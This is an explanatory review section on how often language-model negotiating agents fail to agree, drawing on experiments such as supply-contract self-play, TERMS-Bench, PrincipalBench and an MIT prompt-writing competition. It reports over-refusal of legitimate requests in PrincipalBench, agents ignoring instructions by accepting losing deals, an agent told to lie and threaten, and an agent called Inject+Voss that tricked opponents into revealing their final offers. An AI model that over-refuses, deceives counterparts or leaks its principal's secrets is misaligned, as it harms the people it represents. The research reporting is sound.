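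## How often language-model negotiators fail to agree

Agents running on ordinary models seem to reach an impasse rarely, whereas an agent that rejected every deal giving it the smaller share would do so often. However, agreement rates are easy to misread.

Researchers must know when a deal was possible to count missed deals. They could only estimate this on eBay, but they know it in experiments where they assign the reservation values themselves.

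Studies of impasse also have to count bad deals, because an agent that accepted every offer would never reach an impasse. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900, a sale that counts as a success in an agreement rate.

Finally, a fair comparison between people and models requires giving both the same task. In the house sale, human pairs who could talk had an agreement rate seven percentage points higher than pairs who could exchange only numbers, so a difference of that size between people in one experiment and models in another is little evidence that people and models differ.

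### A buyer with private information

Liang and Xu ran supply-contract experiments with a known bargaining zone and counted the losing deals. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the number of units and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40. The agents exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree.

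A deal was always possible. Suppose the buyer expects demand for about 80 units and orders 80. Because demand varies, the buyer will sell about 76 on average, for roughly $4,560. The units cost the seller 80 × $30 = $2,400 to make, so any payment between $2,400 and $4,560 benefits both sides.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations. The table covers the 2,160 in which each of nine models negotiated against itself. A losing deal here is a contract with a negative expected profit for one side.

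| Models | Agreement rate | Average rounds | Losing deals, as a share of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. Only 24 negotiations ended in an impasse, while 138 ended in a losing deal. Losing deals made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements, 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, and 2.9% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model of the weakest three.

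In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The prompt told agents to refuse such contracts, so these buyers either ignored the instruction or miscalculated. The buyer's calculation is easier to get wrong than the seller's, because the buyer has to estimate its sales, while the seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30.

The 24 impasses still destroyed about twice as much joint profit as the 138 losing deals, because an impasse wastes the whole gain, whereas the gain from a losing deal usually goes to the other side. The principal who loses money, however, would have preferred an impasse.

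The agents were also slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average when rational bargainers would need 1.25. If a rational buyer opens, its first offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, a rational buyer with high demand accepts at once, while one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. One reason the agents took longer is that sellers who opened proposed about 60 units on average, which was halfway between the two levels of demand and matched neither.

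Under the rules in the prompts, each extra round reduced the value of a deal by 10% to 60%, depending on the condition and the side. After this reduction, the agents obtained 66.2% of the possible gain, compared with 96.4% for rational bargainers. Liang and Xu treat such large reductions as a stress test, because a round between two agents takes seconds and would rarely cost a firm so much.

Liang and Xu also ran 1,920 negotiations between different models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and every one ended in a deal, so self-play doesn't explain the high agreement rate.

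The width of the bargaining zone may explain much of the 98.9% agreement rate. In the example above, the zone is $2,160 wide, or 62% of the price at its midpoint, compared with about 4% in the house sale. Even if the seller demanded $1,000 too much and the buyer offered $1,000 too little, they would still have room for a deal. Given this difference, 98.9% is not obviously better than the 97.2% that people achieved in the house sale when they could talk. Liang and Xu also cite experiments in which people negotiating supply contracts with private information mostly agreed, and without much delay.

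### People and models in the same game

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 people play a trading game and then gave the same games to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player privately values the other colours at between 10 cents and $1. If one player values blue at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, both can gain when the first trades blue chips for the second's green ones.

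Each player proposes three trades, and the other two accept or reject them. Human players earned real money from their gains. Qian and colleagues also tested Bayesian agents, simple programs that estimate the other players' valuations from their past responses and propose the trade with the highest expected profit. No game mixed people with agents, or one kind of agent with another.

The table shows results for games with three colours. The first column gives the three players' total gain from trading as a share of the most they could have gained.

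| Players | Share of possible gain | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people rejected their proposals more often than the models rejected one another's. The models tended to offer many chips for a few, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. In games with two colours, Gemini lost 31 cents on average when its proposals were accepted, so it was often proposing deals that left it worse off.

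Accepting trades readily did not bring the models larger gains. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini did worse. The Bayesian agents did best, although other players often rejected their proposals. Players in this game can try again on a later turn, so a rejection is not an impasse, and a player whose proposals are never rejected is probably asking for too little. Models that accepted early sometimes gave away chips they needed for a better trade later.

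Both models date from 2024, and not all models from that period and the next were as generous. Qian and colleagues also tried the smaller o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 90% of these models' proposals swapped one chip for one chip. They rarely proposed trades that would lose them value, but they gained little. The players also exchanged no messages, which ruled out insults, threats and arguments about fairness.

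Other comparisons with people have had broadly similar results. In *Talking terms*, Kirshner, Pan and Wu had agents negotiate supply contracts and compared the results with an earlier study of people. The agents behaved much like people in many ways but were more inclined to agree. This increased the total profit but may have made its division less equal.

In another experiment, Kirshner and colleagues deceived agents into believing that their costs were higher than they were. This false belief could raise the supplier's profit while lowering the retailer's and the combined profit. As in the house sale, an error in one's own favour could be profitable, but here the researchers introduced the error, so the experiment does not show whether models make such errors unprompted.

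When a person bargains with a model, the model's readiness to agree may make little difference to how soon they reach a deal. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people divide 100 points with another person or with an agent running on a GPT model. The players had three chances to agree, and waiting reduced the value of a deal. Pairs that included an agent did not agree significantly sooner or later than pairs of people. People offered less to the agent than to another person, so how fairly people treat an opponent seems to depend partly on who the opponent is.

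### Business-school cases and simulated markets

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models negotiated with one another over a job offer, a price and a licensing contract, using cases from an MBA negotiation course. Their agreement rates ranged from 78.9% for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5% for Grok-4.1-fast, with GPT-5 at 96.1%. Most models always did at least as well as their alternative to a deal, but ERNIE-4.5 did so 95.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.5%.

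These rates are lower than those in the supply-contract experiments, but they include some technical failures, because Zhu and colleagues recorded no deal if they could not verify that the two agents had submitted the same final terms. They also chose the models partly for their ability to close a deal when one was possible and walk away when none was. Randomly chosen models might have done worse at both.

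MBA students also negotiated with GPT-5, reaching a deal in 92.1% of 89 negotiations over the price of a property and 92.7% of 55 over a job offer. These figures can't show whether people or models are more willing to agree, because Zhu and colleagues did not have students negotiate these cases with each other.

In a different job-offer case, students negotiated with other students, and each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The 23 student pairs obtained 87% of the possible joint gain on average, compared with 96% for GPT-5, 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a contract has several terms, negotiators can reach agreement and still miss much of the possible joint gain.

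In their TERMS-Bench study, Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly against judging agents by their agreement rates. Each of the 13 models negotiated 1,800 times with a simulated opponent, and a deal was possible in two-thirds of these negotiations. The opponent never accepted an offer worse than its reservation value, and it walked away only from such offers.

The table includes a simple program that always conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation value.

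| Agent | Agreement rate when a deal was possible | Share of the gain per deal | Share of the gain, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| 30% program | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |

The simple 30% program had the joint highest agreement rate but earned far less than most of the models. GLM-5.1 missed nearly 5% of the possible deals but got such good terms in the others that it tied for first place. A firm that chose its agent by agreement rate would prefer the 30% program to GLM-5.1.

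When no deal could meet both sides' reservation values, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once in 600 attempts. The newer models therefore don't accept just any deal, at least when the prompt states their reservation value.

GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of the possible deals. Telling it the opponent's actual characteristics recovered little of what it lost, so its main problem was choosing its own moves rather than judging the opponent. In the supply-contract negotiations, where it accepted many losing contracts, the same model reached agreement at least 90% of the time. The difference suggests that agreement depends at least as much on the task as on any general willingness to agree.

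A model may miss a deal without deciding to refuse it. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues placed nine older open-weight models in a simulated freight market, where they competed with specialised negotiating programs. As carriers, eight of the models won a customer on 38% to 100% of days, but the largest version of DeepSeek-R1 did so on 2.5%. Its replies took about 92 seconds on the researchers' computer, just over the 90-second limit, so it forfeited nearly every negotiation. A smaller version once lost a deal because it tried three times in a row to accept an offer but added a price each time, which the rules did not allow.

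Some of the models that won customers most often did so by charging low prices. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B won a customer every day, but their prices averaged $113 and $136 below the reference price for the route, respectively. Llama 3.3 70B won a customer on 82% of days and averaged $25 above the reference price, even with days without a customer counted as zero.

### Why Project Deal has no impasse rate

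Anthropic's Project Deal is useful field evidence because the agents traded real belongings. They made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, so at most 37% of the items sold, but not every unsold item was a missed deal.

An unsold item is a missed deal only if some employee would have paid at least the seller's minimum price for it. If 200 items, including those sold, had such a buyer, the agents missed 14 deals, or 7%; if 400 did, they missed 214, or more than half. The number of items with such a buyer is unknown because Claude's interviews lasted less than ten minutes, far too short to ask each employee what every item was worth to them.

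Three parallel runs of the market with the same employees and items give a rough clue, though in two of them about half of the agents ran on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Together with the run that counted, they produced 782 deals, and 161 items sold at least twice. If an item could sell only once per run, those 161 items account for at most 644 deals, so at least 138 others sold exactly once. At least 299 items therefore sold in at least one run, and at least 113 of them did not sell in the run that counted.

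Even these 113 may not have been missed deals. Each employee started with $100, so a buyer who bought a lamp in one run may have spent the money on a bicycle in another. Some of the sales may also have been mistakes. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had, which could be a losing deal at any price.

Anthropic could measure an impasse rate in such a market by asking employees afterwards for the most they would have paid for each item in a random sample. It could then calculate the best set of trades their budgets allowed and compare it with the trades the agents made.

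### Missing causes or a readiness to agree

High agreement rates might mean that language models lack the human causes of impasse. The models might instead have some of these causes, along with a trained readiness to agree that usually outweighs them. In that case, a firm that makes its agents tougher might remove the readiness and leave the causes of impasse in place.

Models do show these biases in other tasks, where they overrated their chances of winning debates and sided with the user in personal disputes. It would therefore be surprising if they bargained without any bias. The generous proposals of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also seem to reflect a readiness to agree. Qian and colleagues consider the causes unclear but suggest that models may have learned this readiness from cooperative dialogues during instruction tuning.

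But eagerness to please does not explain the newer models' frequent agreement well. In the property negotiations that ended in a deal, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain against MBA students. Liang and Xu's three strongest models made no losing deals in self-play, and the newer models in TERMS-Bench almost always walked away when they should have. These agents seem to agree often because, like good negotiators, they recognise profitable deals.

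Prompts can also make agents less likely to agree. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse in the competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which ran more than 180,000 negotiations.

Models may have inherited the human tendency to favour equal splits, which makes agreement easier when both sides interpret that norm in the same way. In some of Liang and Xu's negotiations, delay cost the buyer much more than the seller, and theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gain, but buyers got 40%. When delay cost the seller more, theory predicted about 91% for the buyer, but buyers got only 71%. All nine models divided the gain more equally than theory predicted.

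Unlike the lawsuit, the experiments with the highest agreement rates also left agents little to misjudge through self-serving bias or overconfidence. Liang and Xu gave agents the formulas for their profits, and Zhang and colleagues told each agent its reservation value.

A narrow bargaining zone alone may not be enough to make agents fail. A variant of TERMS-Bench based on the price histories of 831 Amazon products made the zone about a tenth as wide as in the original benchmark, relative to the range of prices the agents could name. The stronger models tended to capture a larger share of the gain than in the original, which would have been difficult if many of their talks had begun to fail. But the agents still knew their reservation values, and the product information gave them a useful reference price.

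An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how vague the facts are and how tough the agents are told to be. Half of the pairs would negotiate a lawsuit with stated odds, and half would judge the odds from a long case file. Within each half, some prompts would ask the agents to settle if they reasonably could, and others would tell them to accept nothing worse than the result they expect at trial. Legal costs would be low to keep the bargaining zone narrow.

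If the agents had no self-serving bias, telling them to be tough should prevent about as many deals when they read the case file as when they are told the odds, apart from failures caused by random errors in reading the file. If a readiness to agree had been hiding the bias, tough agents should fail to agree much more often with the case file than with the stated odds, mainly in pairs where each side had overestimated its own chances.

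## Why talks between language-model agents break down

Language-model agents usually agree when a deal is possible, but a few experiments have produced hundreds of failures, and one produced tens of thousands. Most of these failures have plausible causes other than an inherited human bias.

### Instructions to be aggressive

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had an agent representing self-driving vehicles bargain over road space with an agent representing human drivers. Both ran on Google's Gemma3-12B. In each of five rounds, both agents claimed a share of the road and sent a message. They reached a deal as soon as their claims totaled no more than 100%. If they reached no deal, a formula divided the road in proportion to the density of each kind of traffic.

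Each round after the first reduced the value of any share by 10%, so the formula's division was worth only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its first-round value. With equal traffic on both sides, each agent could expect 50% × 0.66 = 33% if talks failed and should have accepted anything above that at the start. Failure lost the same 34% under other traffic mixes. A deal that benefited both sides was therefore always possible, and every failure was an impasse.

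The agents agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials (69.4%). In half of the trials, the prompt also included an explanation that self-driving vehicles can drive closer together, while human drivers need more room to be safe.

| Instructions | Agreement rate with the traffic facts | Agreement rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents aggressive | 31.9% | 29.6% |
| Only the human drivers' agent fair | 54.8% | 70.4% |
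| Both agents fair | 99.3% | 100.0% |

When only the self-driving vehicles' agent was fair, the totals imply an agreement rate of about 85%. The difference from the middle row may come from the wording of the prompts. The middle row's prompt told the aggressive agent to seek road space even if this "harms" the other side, while the prompt in the reverse case said only that doing so might reduce the other side's share.

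Each side could read the traffic facts in its own favour, since one side's vehicles need more room and the other's use room more efficiently. Aggressive pairs agreed about as often with these facts as without them, although they should have agreed less often with them if toughness exposed a hidden self-serving bias. The evidence is mixed, however, because deals were less common with the facts when an aggressive agent for the self-driving vehicles met a fair opponent. A paragraph about braking distances also leaves much less to interpret than a case file.

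Zhou and colleagues looked for what they call conflict escalation, in which one agent dismisses the other's position or presses it to give way, and the other responds by raising its own claim. This happened in all 330 breakdowns but in only 20 (2.7%) of the agreements.

Most of the agreements, however, ended too soon to include any escalation, because an agent can't raise its claim before the second round. The 330 breakdowns took ten turns each, or 3,300 of the experiment's 4,958 turns. That leaves 1,658 turns for 750 agreements, an average of about 2.2 each, and a single round takes two. At most 79 agreements could have gone past the first round, so escalation occurred in at least a quarter of the agreements that lasted long enough for it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that longer talks give agents more chances to escalate and that the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

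Successful and failed talks differed more in the agents' numerical claims than in their language. When one agent pressed the other to give way, the other pressed back about equally often in successful talks (43%) and failed ones (42%). But it raised its claim 42% of the time in successful talks and 67% in failed ones. One pair's claims added up to 105% of the road at the start and 142% at the end.

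The prompts asked for aggressive bargaining but did not tell agents to raise their claims when criticised. The model may have learned this behaviour from text of human quarrels, in which case the prompt triggered it. The behaviour rarely appeared without such a prompt, since pairs of fair agents failed to reach a deal only once in 270 trials.

### Warm and ruthless prompts

The MIT competition tested a much wider range of instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes how 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which competed in a round-robin tournament. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the prompts.

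| Exercise | Average agreement rate | Lowest for any agent | Highest for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | 9% | 96% |
| Used chair | 68% | 40% | 86% |
| Employment contract | 69% | 44% | 84% |
| Rental contract | 63% | 39% | 87% |

The same model could agree almost always or almost never, depending on its prompt. The researchers had strengthened the influence of the prompts by telling every agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. The competition is therefore better evidence about the effects of instructions than about habits models acquire in training.

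GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness). Warmer agents made more deals in all four exercises. Each extra point of warmth was associated with about 2% higher odds of a deal in the table sale and about 1% higher odds in the other three.

Warmer agents gained more on average because they made more deals. In the table sale, each additional point of warmth was associated with an average gain about 12 cents higher across all negotiations, but about 12 cents lower among those that ended in a deal.

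The evidence linking dominance to impasse is weaker than the researchers' summary implies. An agent's own dominance was not statistically significantly related to its chance of a deal in any of the four exercises. When the analysis included both agents' scores, the other side's dominance was associated with fewer deals, but only in the table sale. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

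These results are correlations, because entrants chose what to write in their prompts. Someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a more careful one. One entrant's whole prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", which scored zero for both warmth and dominance. In a printed transcript, that agent asks $200 for a chair and keeps refusing to lower the price until the buyer leaves.

Another agent, called The Art of the Deal, had instructions to lie, threaten and win at all costs. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. These walkouts resemble the human readiness to punish an insulting opponent, but the failure in one transcript can be explained more simply.

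The seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so both would have gained from any price in between. The selling agent, named The Art of the Deal, opened at $150, called the buyer's offers laughable and would not go below $140. The buyer stayed polite, offered $120 and then left to buy from the shop. Even a buyer with no feelings should refuse to pay $140 when it can get a similar chair for $120.

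Researchers could test whether rudeness itself matters by keeping every offer the same and changing only the tone of the messages. If agents walked away from rude sellers but accepted the same prices from polite ones, that would be much better evidence of inherited spite.

Warmth can also lead to deals that should not have happened. An agent called Therapist 2.0, which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, sold the same chair with a small cushion for $126. The buyer lost on this deal unless the cushion was worth at least $6 to them.

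### Biases that arrive with the mandate

An agent with no bias of its own can still fail to reach a deal because its principal is biased. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found in *Agentic Interactions* that agents inherit differences between the people who instruct them. Human bias can therefore enter a negotiation through the goals and limits that the principal sets, as well as through the model's training.

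In the house sale, for example, errors of $6,000 on each side left no price that suited both. If a seller and a buyer with such errors give their limits to agents, the agents will fail to agree even if both are rational. The failure may be harder to avoid than if the people negotiated directly, because a person who hears good arguments during the talks can reconsider, but an agent with a fixed limit can't change it if it has no way to consult its principal.

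Principals may also pass on mistaken ideas about how to bargain. In the MIT competition, 157 people entered both the preliminary and the final round. After seeing how their first agents had performed, they wrote prompts that were on average less warm and more dominant, although warmer agents had reached more deals in the preliminary round. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure caused the change.

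Language-model agents may reach an impasse because of the limits their human principals set, which complicates any claim that the models inherited a cause of impasse from people. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by giving the same agents two sets of limits, one written by people who know which side they are on and one calculated from the true values. Impasses that disappeared with the calculated limits would have come from the principals.

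### Would more loyal agents lose more deals?

Developers have good reason to make agents firmer, because an agent that gives in to pressure represents its user poorly. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how loyal 13 models are to the people they represent. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, contains 75 scenarios in which an agent works for one person, its principal, while talking to another, who probes for secrets, flatters the agent or invents deadlines. An agent can fail by revealing private facts, giving up its principal's position or refusing legitimate requests.

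Nine models failed in about 20% of tests or fewer, three failed in 54% to 75%, and one fell in between. The three worst failed mostly by refusing too much, as when an agent won't summarise its principal's own notes.

Refusing requests is different from refusing deals. GPT-5 was one of the three worst models and failed 93% of the tests on a set of new scenarios. Yet it nearly always reached a deal with other models in the business-school cases described earlier.

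The effect of firmness depends on which price the agent defends. In the house sale, a seller's agent that never goes below the reservation value of $225,000 avoids bad deals without missing good ones. But if it refuses to go below the asking price of $240,000, it can't sell to a buyer who can pay at most $235,000.

An example in Li and Shi shows how easily a seller's minimum price and walk-away price can be confused. The seller asks $15,000 for a car and tells the agent that the minimum is $12,000, but also that the seller will walk away below $11,500. A buyer makes a final offer of $11,500. The agent accepts and remarks that the seller is motivated.

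Li and Shi count this as giving in, breaking the seller's limits and weakening the seller's standing. The agent shouldn't have made the remark. But $11,500 is not below the walk-away price, so if the buyer would otherwise have left, accepting may have been better for the seller than refusing. An agent trained to refuse such offers would sometimes cause an impasse.

Li and Shi tried to improve loyalty with a prompt containing seven rules and by training smaller models to imitate a larger one given such a prompt. With both methods, fewer leaks came with more refusals of legitimate requests. Bargaining may involve a similar trade-off, in which agents that concede less also miss more deals, but PrincipalBench did not measure agreement rates.

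Even if firmness did cause more impasses, the principal might still gain. The buyer's agent trained to bargain with reinforcement learning missed more deals than an untrained agent but earned more on average. Developers could check whether a firmer agent is too firm by comparing each offer it refuses with the principal's true reservation value.

### Secrets between rational agents

Loyal agents also keep their principals' reservation values secret, and secrecy alone can cause impasses. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item. If the ranges of possible values overlap so that neither can be sure a deal is possible, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal unless someone forces the parties to take part or an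 outsider subsidises them.

Suppose the least a seller will accept for a camera is either $100 or $180, and the most a buyer will pay is either $120 or $200. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $120 | $20 |
| $100 | $200 | $100 |
| $180 | $200 | $20 |
| $180 | $120 | no deal possible |

If every possible deal happened, the average gain would be ($20 + $100 + $20 + $0) / 4 = $35 per negotiation.

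A buyer who would pay $200 could pretend that its maximum is $120. A real $120 buyer gets the camera only when the seller's minimum is $100, which is half of the time, and then pays no more than $120 on average. The pretender would therefore gain at least $80 half of the time, or $40 on average. To make honesty worthwhile, the procedure must give the $200 buyer at least $40 on average.

A seller with a minimum of $100 can likewise pretend that it is $180, so it too must expect at least $40. Each of these types turns up half of the time, so the two sides together must receive at least

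0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $40 = $40

per negotiation. But the deals produce only $35, so no procedure can achieve all of them without a subsidy of at least $5 per negotiation.

Suppose a seller with a minimum of $100 must name one final price. If it asks $120, it always sells and gains $20. If it asks $200, it sells half the time and gains $100 per sale, for an average of $50. The seller should therefore ask $200, even though it loses the sale whenever the buyer would have paid $120 but not $200.

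Better reasoning doesn't remove this cause of impasse, because the seller hasn't made a mistake. A weak or overly generous agent might ask $120 and always sell, but a stronger one will work out that asking $200 pays better. A rational agent that had never seen human text would also ask $200.

Many experiments with language models leave this cause out. A deal was always possible in Ríos and colleagues' self-play games and in Liang and Xu's supply contracts. Agreement rates from such experiments may overstate how often agents would reach a deal in markets where neither side knows whether one is possible.

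Language models also sometimes fail to keep secrets, which can prevent this kind of impasse at their principal's expense. Inject+Voss, an agent in the MIT competition, asked its opponents to list their next offers and their best and final offer, and assured them that it would not see the answers. In one chair sale, the buyer replied that its final offer was $120, and the seller accepted at once. This disclosure removed the risk of impasse but gave the seller the whole gain from the deal.

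Training agents to resist such tricks would protect their principals, but it would also restore the conditions under which secrets cause impasses.

### Deals that the software missed

Some reported failures are not failures to agree. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had pairs of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B divide two goods, with 100 units of each. In one condition the agents could write freely, and a program searched their messages for an acceptance and the agreed amounts. It counted 27 deals in 30 negotiations.

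Albayaydh and Zhao then read the three apparent failures in full. In two of them, the agents had reached an agreement but had not confirmed it in the form the program required. One agent left out the required word "ACCEPT", and another wrote it but not on a line of its own.

The third case was partly the model's fault. An agent made a counteroffer and accepted it in the same message, although only the other side could accept it. It also wrote the division as "62/38", a format the program could not read.

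Counting the two missed deals raises the agreement rate from 90% to about 97%. An earlier run with a less reliable version of the program had measured only 70%. Runs can vary by chance, but taking the 70% figure at face value would have meant reporting about nine times as many failures as remained after the audit. When agents had to use a fixed message format, both models in the study reached agreement in every trial.

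The audit looked only at recorded failures, so it could not find the opposite error, a recorded deal that never happened. A published transcript of a chair sale from the MIT competition shows how this could happen. The buyer had offered $100 and then dropped to $90. NegoMate, which won the competition, replied that it accepted the offer of $100, then asked for $110. A program that searched for the word "accept" might have recorded a sale at that point. The two eventually settled on $100.

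A missed acceptance is a measurement error in a study of bias, but it may be an actual impasse in a real market, because two agents that agree in words will exchange nothing if the payment system finds no valid contract. The slow DeepSeek carrier that forfeited nearly all its negotiations in the freight market similarly lost real opportunities.

Researchers need transcripts to tell these cases apart. Albayaydh and Zhao also asked three agents to agree on how to divide five tasks, and only one attempt in 24 succeeded. They suspect that the exercise and its strict message format were too hard for the model, but they could not check because they had not saved the conversations.

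### One flaw, many negotiations

Errors may be more dangerous when many agents share a model. People who misread a contract often misread it in different ways, and most of their colleagues may read it correctly. But if thousands of agents run on the same model with similar prompts, a phrase that confuses one may confuse them all. This is an inference, since none of the experiments described here measured how failures cluster across a market.

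Suppose a firm negotiates with 1,000 suppliers. If it uses 1,000 human negotiators, each with an independent 3% chance of a misunderstanding that ends the talks, it should expect about 30 impasses and will rarely see more than 45. If it instead uses copies of one model, there might be a 3% chance that a new clause in its standard contract confuses every copy badly enough to end the talks. The average is still 30 impasses, but the firm will usually see none and occasionally lose all 1,000 deals.

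Real cases will lie between these extremes. People share biases too, and many can misjudge a dispute in the same direction. Agents that share a model also vary with their prompts, and agreement rates in the competition ranged from 9% to 96%. But some behaviour is uniform. In a simulated auction that Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 times, the winning Llama 4 Scout agent bid exactly its true valuation of $90 every time, while the winning Llama 3.1 8B agent did so only once.

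Even when the average impasse rate is low, there may therefore be a small chance of a very large failure. Running more negotiations with the same model and contract would do little to reveal this risk. Researchers would learn more by varying the contract's wording, the message format and the models on each side, then checking whether failures occur together.

A single repair can fix every copy of a shared flaw, whether the flaw is a bias in the model or a fault in the message format. But someone must first notice that the separate failures have the same cause.
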